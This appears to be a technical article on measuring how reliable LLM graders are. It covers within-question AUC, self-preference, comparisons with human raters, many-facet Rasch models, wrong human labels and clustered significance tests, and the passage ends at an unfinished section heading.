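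In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best. The figure was 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1. These exact percentages depend on how Collot and colleagues generated the simulated graders. The two rates that balanced accuracy averages are more useful for finding where a grader fails, because a strict grader and a lenient one can have the same balanced accuracy.

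Another way to deal with the base rate is to fix it in advance. For each question, Zhou and colleagues took eight answers from each candidate model, four right and four wrong where they could find enough of both. When the groups are balanced, even raw agreement can be safely compared between them.

But the false acceptance rate can still mislead, because the wrong answers in the two groups come from different mixes of models. On easy questions, most wrong answers come from weak candidates, while on hard questions more of them come from strong candidates, whose mistakes are more convincing. Suppose a grader accepts 30% of a weak model's wrong answers and 80% of a strong model's, regardless of the question. If the weak model supplies 90% of the wrong answers to solved questions and half of those to unsolved ones, the false acceptance rate will be 35% in the solved group and 55% in the unsolved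 group, entirely because of which models supplied the answers and not because of the grader's competence.

The solution is to compare the questions the grader solved with those it did not, separately for each candidate. Zhou and colleagues had the reverse problem. They wanted to compare how well graders caught different candidates' mistakes, but the candidates had failed different questions. They therefore used only questions that every candidate had answered wrongly at least once, with one wrong answer from each candidate.

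It also helps to split results by whether the answers come from the grader's own model family, because high competence is less reassuring when they do. Lu and colleagues found that models that solved more problems tended to grade more accurately overall. But better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or related models, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

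### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Differences in difficulty between questions can make a grader look good. Suppose there are ten answers to an easy question, nine of them right, and ten answers to a hard question, one of them right. Without reading any answers, a grader gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the wrong answer scores higher in one. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.90.

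If we compare only answers to the same question, all 18 pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.5, which correctly shows that the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. *Competence, Not Accuracy* calls this the within-question AUC. Anything in the score that depends only on the question cancels out, including a tendency to give low scores to answers to hard questions.

On factual questions, Sonnet's AUC was 0.855 when the comparison mixed answers to different questions and 0.735 when it was limited to answers to the same question. About a third of Sonnet's apparent advantage over guessing therefore came from recognising which questions were easy. On research mathematics, the corresponding AUCs were 0.457 and 0.489, both close to chance.

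Pairwise tests, such as the one by Krumdick and colleagues, already have this protection because both responses in a pair answer the same question.

The method needs at least one right and one wrong answer to each question. This is hardest to get for unsolved questions, because candidates may produce no correct answer. Drawing more answers from strong candidates helps, but some questions, probably the hardest, will still have to be excluded. Questions with an even mix of right and wrong answers count most, because they supply the most right-wrong pairs. With ten answers, a five-five split gives 25 pairs and a nine-one split gives nine.

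*Competence, Not Accuracy* reports a small trial of whether the figure is useful in practice. A system repeatedly revised an AI agent's written instructions, and a grader decided which revisions to keep. On factual questions, a grader with a within-question AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the useful ones. A grader with an AUC of 0.620, which was not reliably above chance, accepted a third of the harmful ones. But the agent with the better grader ended with a slightly lower score (0.825 against 0.842), and accepting revisions at random did better than either (0.875). The trial had only three runs per condition. It suggests that the AUC can predict what kind of errors a grader will make, but not whether using the grader will improve the agent's score.

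The results of Krumdick and colleagues left unclear whether graders accept their own wrong answers because they favour them or just because they grade poorly on questions they have failed. Comparing answers to the same question can also show which explanation is correct.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a grader's preference for its own answers from its difficulty with the questions. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was the worse of two, replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model, and checked whether the grader's choice changed. Across 16 models and nine sets of questions, the grader's difficulty with the questions explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers 6.5 percentage points less often than it chose other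 models' wrong answers. Some self-preference was real, though. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points.

Comparing answers within a question still doesn't prove that a grader's lack of competence causes its errors. Wrong answers to hard questions may be more convincing to any grader, including one that can solve them. One way to check is to have two graders mark the same answers, then compare their accuracy on the questions that only one of them solved. If competence matters, each grader should do relatively better on the questions that it alone solved. If only difficulty matters, the gap between the two graders should be the same on both sets of questions. The cause matters to someone deciding whether to buy a more capable grader, but not to someone who only wants to know which verdicts to distrust.

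### When there are no reference answers

This analysis requires scoring the grader's own answers to the questions. Where no answer key exists, the best substitute is to have people mark those answers along with the candidates', as Krumdick and colleagues did. If people are already paid to mark six answers to each question in a validation study, they would have to mark one more.

If even that is too expensive, the usual substitute is self-consistency, which is how often the grader gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency with whether the most common answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but it was never above 0.6 and was only 0.21 for the smallest model on GPQA.

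Zhou and colleagues used a related measure, entropy, to estimate how hard a question is without knowing the answer. If a model answers a question K times and a share p of the attempts give a particular answer, then

difficulty = −Σ p log p / log K

where the sum runs over the different answers. The result is 0 if all the attempts agree and 1 if they are all different. With eight attempts, of which four give one answer, two give another and the last two give one each, difficulty is 0.58. Zhou and colleagues took eight answers per question from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and their main findings held when they used this estimate instead of the true solving rates. But one small model's uncertainty measures the difficulty of a question in general and may miss the questions that a particular grader can't solve.

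Both measures fail when a model is consistently wrong. A grader that makes the same mistake in all eight attempts has an entropy of 0, so the question looks solved. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) examines this failure in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answering short questions. It proposes combining entropy with a second classifier, trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct. Training the classifier requires reference answers for some questions, but not all.

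Consistent mistakes are particularly harmful because these are the mistakes a grader is most likely to share with a candidate. When they share one, the grader will accept the wrong answer, and a split based on self-consistency will count the question as one the grader can solve. The split can therefore hide the false acceptances it was meant to reveal. A large gap between the two groups of questions is still informative, but a small one is weak evidence that the grader is safe to use on questions it can't solve.

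Asking the grader which questions it could solve is not a reliable way to split the results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predict which questions each of them would get right, without seeing any answers. Each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own, so neither seemed to have special information about its own abilities. A different model given a record of the grader's past successes and failures may predict the grader's competence as well as the grader itself can.

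One can also use the hidden-solver formula in reverse to infer a grader's competence from its AUC. This requires human labels for the candidates' answers, but the grader doesn't have to attempt the questions. For Sonnet on GPQA, the inferred competence was 0.602, close to the 0.626 measured directly. For Haiku it was 0.691, far above the 0.540 measured directly and almost twice the 0.353 measured on SuperGPQA. Even an accurate estimate is one figure for a whole set of questions, so it doesn't show which ones the grader can't solve.

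## Splitting results by human disagreement and modelled difficulty

A question can be hard for a grader and easy for people, or the reverse. Accountants may all agree that an answer to the lease question in *No Free Labels* is wrong, while a grader that can't do the accounting accepts it. People may also disagree about whether a summary is coherent, even though they don't have to solve a problem to judge it. Splitting results by how much people agree therefore reveals different weaknesses from splitting them by the grader's competence.

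Splitting results by human agreement requires several independent ratings of each answer, whereas splitting them by the grader's competence requires an answer key and the grader's own attempts at the questions. Splitting by human agreement therefore works for criteria such as clarity that have no answer key.

Knowing how much people agree with each other mainly helps to interpret cases where the grader disagrees with them. If a grader contradicts a verdict that five people share, it is probably wrong, but if they split three to two, the majority verdict is uncertain and the grader's view may be defensible. Krumdick and colleagues discarded answers without a clear human verdict, so their results cover only answers that people found reasonably clear.

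### Agreement on items where people are unanimous

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, grouped items by the share of people who chose the most common label. One of their data sets, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs. Five people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the grader, the results for one part of MNLI were:

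| People choosing the most common label | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha, grader and majority | Raw agreement, grader and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |

Overall, the grader looks as good as a person (0.72 against 0.70). But when all five people agreed on a pair, the grader disagreed with them 11% of the time. These cases make up about a third of its disagreements with the majority, and human inconsistency is unlikely to explain many of them. On SNLI, a similar data set, the grader disagreed with 20% of the unanimous labels.

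When people disagree about an item, almost any grader looks good in comparison. Suppose two people give opposite verdicts on an answer. Their agreement with each other is 0%, but a third verdict has to match one of theirs, so even a coin flip agrees with a human verdict half the time. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where random labels appeared to match people better than people matched each other when most items were disputed.

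The comparison on unanimous items is unfair in the opposite direction, against the grader. The alpha between people is 1.00 only because the researchers chose items on which all five agreed, and a sixth person would have disagreed with some of the labels too. The 11% is a useful estimate of how often the grader errs on clear cases, but the gap between 0.83 and 1.00 doesn't show that the grader is worse than a person.

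A grader can also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other and still fail on clear items. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to sort what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it into four categories. The grader's kappa with a person was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people, which suggests that the categories were hard for anyone to tell apart. But where both people agreed, the grader matched them on only 44.9% of items. Merging the four categories into two raised this to 85.2%, so most of the grader's errors on these items were between categories that the merge combined.

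### A fair comparison with people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* tested whether graders really outperform people on disputed items. It reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks, in which people had rated summaries of computer code, commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why) and the readability of code. The graders were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large respectively, the best performers in the original studies. These are the alphas for five of the nine comparisons:

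| What people rated | Raters per item | Between people | Grader and median rating | One person and median of the others | Share of contested items | Between people on contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 3 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 4% | 0.03 |
| Python summaries, content | 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 12% | −0.02 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 6 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.24 |
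| Commit messages, "why" | 6 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Readability | 9 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 7% | −0.02 |

A summary counts as contested if all three of its ratings differ. A commit message is contested if its ratings are at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, and a piece of code is contested for readability if fewer than a third of its raters gave the median rating.

On contested "why" messages, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while people had only 0.40 with one another. GPT-4 seems to understand these messages better than people do. But the median of six ratings cancels out much of the individual raters' error, so GPT-4 had a more stable target than a person who is compared with one other person. The held-out-human baseline gives people a similar target:

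1. Set aside one person's ratings.
2. For each item, take the median of the other five ratings.
3. Pair that median with the rating set aside.
4. Repeat for all six people and calculate one alpha from all the pairs.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, one person's correlation with the average of k others is

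r / √(r + (1 − r) / k)

With r = 0.40 and k = 5, the result is 0.55. On the contested messages, the held-out baseline was 0.57, which cut GPT-4's lead to a statistically insignificant 0.06.

Even this comparison uses the same ratings to select the contested items and to measure human agreement on them. Some messages end up in the contested group only because one person made a slip, which lowers agreement between people but has little effect on GPT-4's score. The split-panel control uses different people for the two jobs:

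1. Divide the six raters into two groups of three.
2. Use the first group's ratings to decide which messages are contested.
3. On those messages, calculate the held-out baseline and the grader's agreement from the second group's ratings alone.
4. Repeat for all 20 ways of choosing the first group and average the results.

GPT-4's lead then fell to 0.03. Compared directly with individual raters, without pooling, it still had a small but significant lead of 0.07, though that comparison does not correct for selection.

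Selection had a larger effect on the code summaries. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out baseline for content by 0.43 in both languages. With only three raters, the panel is too small to split, so the paper used a human-only control, which puts a person in the grader's place:

1. Treat one of the three raters as the grader.
2. Call a summary contested if the other two disagree about it.
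3. Compare the stand-in grader's agreement with the pair's median rating to the pair's agreement with each other.
4. Repeat for each rater and average the results.

The human stand-ins beat the human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored the same way on the same summaries, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its apparent superiority on contested summaries is therefore what we would expect from an ordinary panel member, or slightly less.

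Across all items, the graders were below the held-out baseline in all nine comparisons, although the difference for readability was not significant. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results. The main exception was CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents negotiate a score. It reached 0.52 on readability, against 0.40 for a held-out person, and its lead was significant once the researchers scored both against the same raters. This may be because combining several agents' opinions removes noise, as pooling human ratings does.

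Alpha, like kappa, depends on how varied the ratings are, so it is hard to compare between groups. Opus had an alpha of −0.03 on unanimous "why" messages but 0.63 on messages with slight disagreement. The paper attributes the low figure to skewed scores in the unanimous group. Average differences in points would show more clearly whether Opus was worse on the unanimous messages.

To produce a single score, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* proposes weighting each item by the average distance between a random score and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings. Negative weights are set to zero. On a five-point scale with all scores equally common, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 give a weight of 2, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give 0. Contested "why" messages make up half the items but only 17% of the total weight. GPT-4 scores 0.87 on this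 measure, where 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement between people.

Calderon and colleagues make the held-out comparison a formal test. They leave out one person at a time and check whether the model represents the remaining people better than that person does, with an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the test to data sets in which different people rated different items, and finds that about 100 items are often enough. A pass on the whole data set can still hide failures on clear items, so it would be safer to run either test on the clear items separately.

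### The Rasch model and its many-facet version

Two people may give an answer different scores because one of them is stricter, not because the answer is hard to judge. Grouping items by raw disagreement can't distinguish these cases. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, can. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a person answers a question correctly:

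P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, it is 73%, and at two units it is 88%.

The many-facet Rasch model extends this to ratings. Let P(c) be the probability that a rater gives an answer the score c. Then

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

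where θ is now the quality of the answer, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the dimension in question, such as coherence, and τ(c) is how hard it is to get from score c to the next one. Suppose θ is 1.5, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.3 and τ for the step from 3 to 4 is 0.2. The total is 0.5, so a 4 is e^0.5 = 1.65 times as likely as a 3. For a rater who is one unit stricter, a 4 is only 0.61 times as likely as a 3.

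In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted such models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech, using comments that people had already rated. The language models ranked comments much as people did, with a correlation of 0.916, but they needed stronger evidence before they marked a comment as dehumanising, violent or calling for genocide. On the question about violence, the five answer options did not work as an ordered scale for the language models, but an agreement figure alone would not have revealed this because they agreed closely with one another (an alpha of 0.758).

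### Whether graders and people find the same summaries hard to rate

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used the many-facet model to compare human raters with 17 open models of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. The comparison used SummEval, which contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency (whether the article supports what the summary states).

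Cong and colleagues fitted one model to the human scores and another to the graders' scores. They calculated a "residual hardness" for each combination of summary and dimension, which is the average distance between the actual scores and the scores the fitted model predicted. For example, if the model predicts scores of 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 from three raters and they give 5, 3 and 4, the distances are 0.8, 0.8 and 0, so the residual hardness is 0.53.

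Graders and people partly agreed on which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.371 between their quality estimates. They hardly agreed on which were hard to rate, and the correlation in residual hardness was only 0.089 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and dimension.

Combinations with residual hardness above a group's own median count as hard for that group:

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for graders |
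|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

These percentages are relative, because using the median as the cutoff makes each column average about 50%. The 74.7% means that graders' scores for consistency are less predictable than their other scores, not that they are usually wrong. The contrast is still plausible, because judging consistency requires checking each claim against the article, which may be difficult for small models, while people have more room to apply personal standards when they judge coherence.

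Part of the disagreement over quality comes from the human panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that the average scores of SummEval's experts and crowdworkers were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07, depending on the dimension). A 32-billion-parameter grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, but their scores did not depend on which system had written the summary. People can therefore agree closely without rating what the researchers want to measure.

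Using only the experts and the seven largest graders, Cong and colleagues found a much higher correlation in quality, 0.688. The correlation in residual hardness stayed at 0.092, so the mixed panel does not explain its low value.

Measurement noise may explain some of the contrast between 0.371 and 0.089. An average over three or eight distances is imprecise, and imprecision in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero. If the reliability of residual hardness were 0.3 for people and 0.7 for graders, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.09. Cong and colleagues report high reliability for the quality estimates (0.86 for people and 0.95 for graders) but do not report reliability for residual hardness. The contrast may therefore overstate how much difficulty differs between graders and people.

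Residual hardness also measures how unpredictable scores are rather than whether they are wrong. If all 17 graders overlook the same false claim in an otherwise good summary and give it a 5, the model will probably predict their scores well, and the summary will look easy. Self-consistency has the same weakness when used as a substitute for competence.

*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, found more overlap between what is difficult for people and for machines. When two automated graders disagreed on whether an answer was correct, people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the graders agreed. But people agreed on the other 73%, so disagreement between graders is only a rough guide to which answers people will dispute.

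Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for graders. These made up 23.3% of the total. The predictor used the words of the article and summary, their lengths, and counts of sentences, digits and negations. Its AUC was 0.631, modestly better than chance. It did best on relevance, with an AUC of 0.717. For consistency, the AUC was 0.633, and digits and negations were among the most influential features, which fits the idea that detailed factual claims are hard for graders to check.

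The text-based predictor's overall AUC is less impressive than it looks because ranking cases by dimension alone would give almost the same value, 0.626. The dimension is not among the predictor's listed inputs, yet in the published counts 36% of consistency ratings were easy for people and hard for graders, compared with 12% of coherence ratings. At present, a team deciding which ratings to send to people would gain about as much from picking out the consistency ratings as from analysing the text.

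### What the models assume and how many raters they need

The many-facet model assumes that its terms are additive, so a strict rater must be equally strict with every answer, apart from random variation. A grader that is accurate on questions it can solve and lenient on those it can't violates this assumption. The model has no term for that pattern, so some of it will end up in the residuals and some may distort the estimates of quality. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters or the questions, rather than adjusting the model to remove it.

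The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent after accounting for quality, severity and the other terms. When several graders share a mistake, the Rasch model tends to treat it as a feature of the answer. Adding more graders of the same kind then makes the estimates look more precise without making them more accurate. A grader's severity may also change over time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that this can happen with human raters and needs monitoring.

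With only one grader and one prompt, the grader's effect on the results can't be separated from the effect of the answers. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short answers against ten-point checklists. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Measuring the grader itself requires correct labels, or at least several graders or several versions of the prompt.

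The number of human raters needed depends on the purpose. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* requires at least four for a useful held-out baseline and six for the split-panel control. For estimating average quality, the mean score of k raters has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one rater. Narayanan estimates R at 0.56 for one expert's coherence scores in SummEval, so the mean of three experts' scores would have a reliability of 0.79. Reaching 0.90 would take about seven experts.

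Finding out whether people dispute a particular answer is harder. Suppose 80% of qualified people would accept an answer and 20% would reject it. Three raters will be unanimous about it 52% of the time, six raters 26% and nine raters 13%. The answers on which three raters agree therefore include many that a larger panel would dispute.

Many-facet models also require a record of who gave each rating, and the items that raters scored have to overlap so that the raters' severities can be compared. Few data sets meet these conditions. Cong and colleagues used SummEval alone, partly because they knew of no public summarisation benchmark that suited the method better.

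### Hard items with wrong human labels

When a grader contradicts the human label, the label may be wrong, and this is more likely the better the grader is. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and the grader's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. Wrong labels then cause 11% of the disagreements if the grader is right on 80% of answers, and 60% if it is right on 98%.

Labels can be wrong even when the experts were unanimous. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check SummEval's summaries for claims that the article did not support. The original label counted a summary as consistent only if all three experts had given it the top score. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 cases where at least one model disagreed with the label. Both models disagreed with it in 63 of these cases, and the reviewers sided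 with the models in 55 of those 63 (87.3%). The 55 include all 34 cases where both models reported an unsupported claim that the three experts had apparently missed.

These reviewers saw the original labels and the models' explanations, which probably made them more likely to side with the models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a blinded check. It compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a fast grader that returns probabilities without text. A team member reviewed disputed items without seeing the labels or the graders' verdicts. On HaluEval, which tests whether evidence supports an answer, the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of the 26 items that both graders had supposedly missed. With corrected labels, GPT-6 scored 98.3% on the 240 answers in this part of the check.

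The same check found that wrong labels did not explain JEV's poor results on JudgeBench. Of 69 disputed items, the reviewer found GPT-6 right on 57 and JEV right on only one, and reached no decision on the other 11. A team therefore can't dismiss a grader's errors on hard items as label noise without checking the items.

Wrong labels are also concentrated among the items that look hardest. Li and colleagues measured difficulty by counting how many of 13 other graders got an item wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, both JEV and GPT-6 scored nearly 100%. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts. The graders may share some mistakes on these items, but many of the labels are also questionable. JEV's weakness appeared on items of intermediate difficulty, those that six to nine of the graders got wrong, where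 it trailed GPT-6 by 15.3 points. Comparing only the easiest and hardest items would not have revealed this gap.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar problem in image recognition. Strict filters for images that models fail on selected mostly images that were mislabeled or showed several objects. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used item response models to flag suspicious labels. The most common cause was an automatic rule used to build the benchmark, which could mark a response correct for meeting a surface requirement even when the other response served the request better. Other flagged labels were errors copied from older data sets, and some items had no single best answer.

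Reviewers make mistakes too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, an annotator checked labels whose correctness the researchers already knew. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but called 29% of the wrong labels correct. If f is the share of correct labels that a reviewer calls wrong and m is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer misses, then

true share of wrong labels = (observed share − f) / (1 − f − m)

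With f = 0 and m = 0.29, an annotator who finds 10% of labels wrong has probably missed some, and the true share of wrong labels is about 14%.

Reviewing only the disagreements also biases the result in the grader's favour. Each corrected human label turns an apparent grader error into a correct verdict, while cases where the grader repeated a mistaken human label still count as correct. A fair estimate also needs a random sample of the agreements, mixed with the disagreements so that the reviewer can't tell which is which.

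## Testing whether agreement differs between groups of questions

Even a grader that is equally reliable on all questions will show somewhat different agreement rates in any two groups, because each group contains a limited number of answers. Statistical tests estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

Suppose four candidate models each answer 50 questions, and the grader can solve 30 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, three of the four answers to every solved question are correct, but only one of the four answers to every unsolved question. Comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels gives these counts:

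| Questions | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 87 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 95% |
| Unsolved | 18 | 2 | 18 | 42 | 75% |
| All | 105 | 5 | 21 | 69 | 87% |

A typical validation study would report only the bottom row, perhaps with the overall kappa of 0.73.

### The difference between the two agreement rates

The simplest test compares 95% with 75% directly. If a₁ and a₂ are the agreement rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, the standard error of the difference is

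SE = √[a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₂(1 − a₂)/n₂]

With 120 and 80 answers in the two groups, the standard error of the difference is 5.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10 to 30 points. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 10,000 studies (p = 0.0001).

That calculation wrongly treats the 200 answers as independent observations. Candidate models often make the same mistake on a question, and a grader that makes it too will accept it every time. In the example, the 20 errors on unsolved questions fall on ten of the 20 questions. Four of these have three errors each, because the grader accepted every wrong answer, two have two errors each, and four have one. The errors on solved questions are more scattered, with two on one question and one each on four others.

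The usual correction, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for related questions, adds up the errors within each question before measuring how much they vary. If e is the number of errors on a question and ē the average number per question, then with equal numbers of answers per question

SE = √[Σ(e − ē)²] / n

The unsolved questions average one error each, and the squared differences from that average add up to 28. Their standard error is therefore √28 / 80, or 6.6 points, instead of 4.8. For the solved questions, the standard error rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 points. The 20-point gap now has a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from 6 to 34 points (p = 0.004).

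The design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance, is another measure of the lost information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same question. For the unsolved questions, ρ is 0.29 and the design effect is 1.87, so the 80 answers carry as much information as about 43 independent ones. The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error corrected for clustering was three times the uncorrected one.

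### Resampling whole questions

The formula above works for agreement rates but not for kappa, AC1 or AUC. A clustered bootstrap works for all of them:

1. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30 solved ones, allowing repeats, and 20 from the 20 unsolved ones.
2. Keep all four answers to each question drawn. If a question is drawn twice, include its answers twice.
3. Recalculate the agreement rate or coefficient in each group, and the difference between the groups.
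4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Answers to the same question stay together in the resampling, so a question with three errors adds all three or none. The resampled differences in agreement rate have a spread of 7.0 points, which matches the formula. Resampling individual answers would break up the clusters and again give the interval of 10 to 30 points, which is too narrow.

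Researchers already use this method to validate graders. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its grader and people on whether submissions met individual requirements, with an interval calculated by resampling the 135 submissions.

Neither the formula nor the bootstrap is fully reliable with only 20 unsolved questions. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for corrected standard errors, and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against normal approximations for small evaluations. For clustered questions, it uses a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

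A simpler precaution is to calculate one error rate for each question and compare the two groups of rates with a t-test. *Please Reach Out* (2026), which tested whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, similarly averaged all its prompts into 42 symptom groups and ran its tests on those averages. In the grading example, the t-test gives t = 2.80, p = 0.01 and an interval from 5 to 35 points. The evidence for a gap is still good, but much weaker than the first calculation suggested.

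### Homogeneity tests for kappa and AC1

A homogeneity test asks whether a coefficient has the same value in every group. Kappa is 0.87 on the solved questions and 0.47 on the unsolved ones. The oldest common test, usually credited to the statistician Joseph Fleiss, compares each kappa with their average:

Q = Σ (κᵢ − κ̄)² / Var(κᵢ)

Here κ̄ is an average that gives more weight to the more precisely measured kappas. If the true kappas are equal and the groups are large, Q follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. *The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, gives the variance formula. In the example, the standard errors are 0.053 and 0.092, κ̄ is 0.77 and Q is 13.7 (p = 0.0002).

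Donner, Eliasziw and Klar proposed a different test in 1996, which compares observed counts with those that a common kappa would produce. If the grader and the human labellers both mark a share q of a group's answers correct, the expected shares are

- both "correct": q² + κq(1 − q)
- one of each: 2q(1 − q)(1 − κ)
- both "incorrect": (1 − q)² + κq(1 − q)

The test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all outcomes and groups. For this dataset, the test uses a common kappa of 0.68, which implies 14.4 disagreements on solved questions and 11.6 on unsolved ones. The actual numbers are 6 and 20, and the statistic is 13.1 (p = 0.0003). Albayrak's *Package 'kaphom'* provides free software for this test and several others. The user enters only the three counts for each group.

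The test by Donner and colleagues assumes that the grader and people accept answers equally often. Parpia, Koval and Donner found in *Evaluation of confidence intervals for the kappa statistic* that intervals based on the same approach remain reliable when the two acceptance rates differ by less than 10%. But on the unsolved questions in the example, the grader accepts 45% of answers and people accept 25%. Graders that are too lenient on questions they can't solve will often violate the assumption, so Fleiss's test, which allows different acceptance rates, is the safer choice.

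For AC1, the values are 0.92 and 0.54. Honda and Ohyama fit a model with the same AC1 in both groups and test how strongly the data pull the two values apart. Their score statistic is about 17.8 for this dataset. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Homogeneity Test of the First-Order Agreement Coefficient in a Stratified Design*, prefer a likelihood ratio test for large groups:

T = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate values − log-likelihood with a common value)

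The best common value is 0.78, the two log-likelihoods are −167.9 and −176.7, and T is 17.7. Both AC1 tests give p below 0.0001, but they also assume equal acceptance rates.

Honda and Ohyama also adapted the Donner test to AC1, and found that it raised false alarms in up to 17% of simulations with two groups. Their score test had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5% in most conditions, but the rate fell to 0.2% with only 20 items per group and an AC1 of 0.9. A test with a rate that low will also miss real differences, which is a problem because an AC1 near 0.9 is common for graders. For small groups, Xu and colleagues recommend an exact test that lists every possible table of counts and adds up the probabilities of those at least as extreme as the observed one. With two groups of 17, their calculations took about eight minutes.

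All the homogeneity tests here assume independent answers. Resampling whole questions, which allows for dependence between answers to the same question, raises the standard error of the difference in kappa from 0.106 to about 0.12 and gives an interval of 0.16 to 0.63. The interval for the difference in AC1 is 0.10 to 0.66. The kappas being compared must also be independent, according to SAS. The kappas for solved and unsolved questions are independent because the two groups don't overlap, but the kappas for two graders that mark the same answers are not.

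Kappa can differ between groups that the grader marks equally well, because reliability coefficients also depend on how much the cases vary, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* notes. Given enough data, a homogeneity test would detect a difference in kappa between a group where half the answers are correct and one where 95% are, even if the grader's error rates were the same in both.

### A regression model of grader errors

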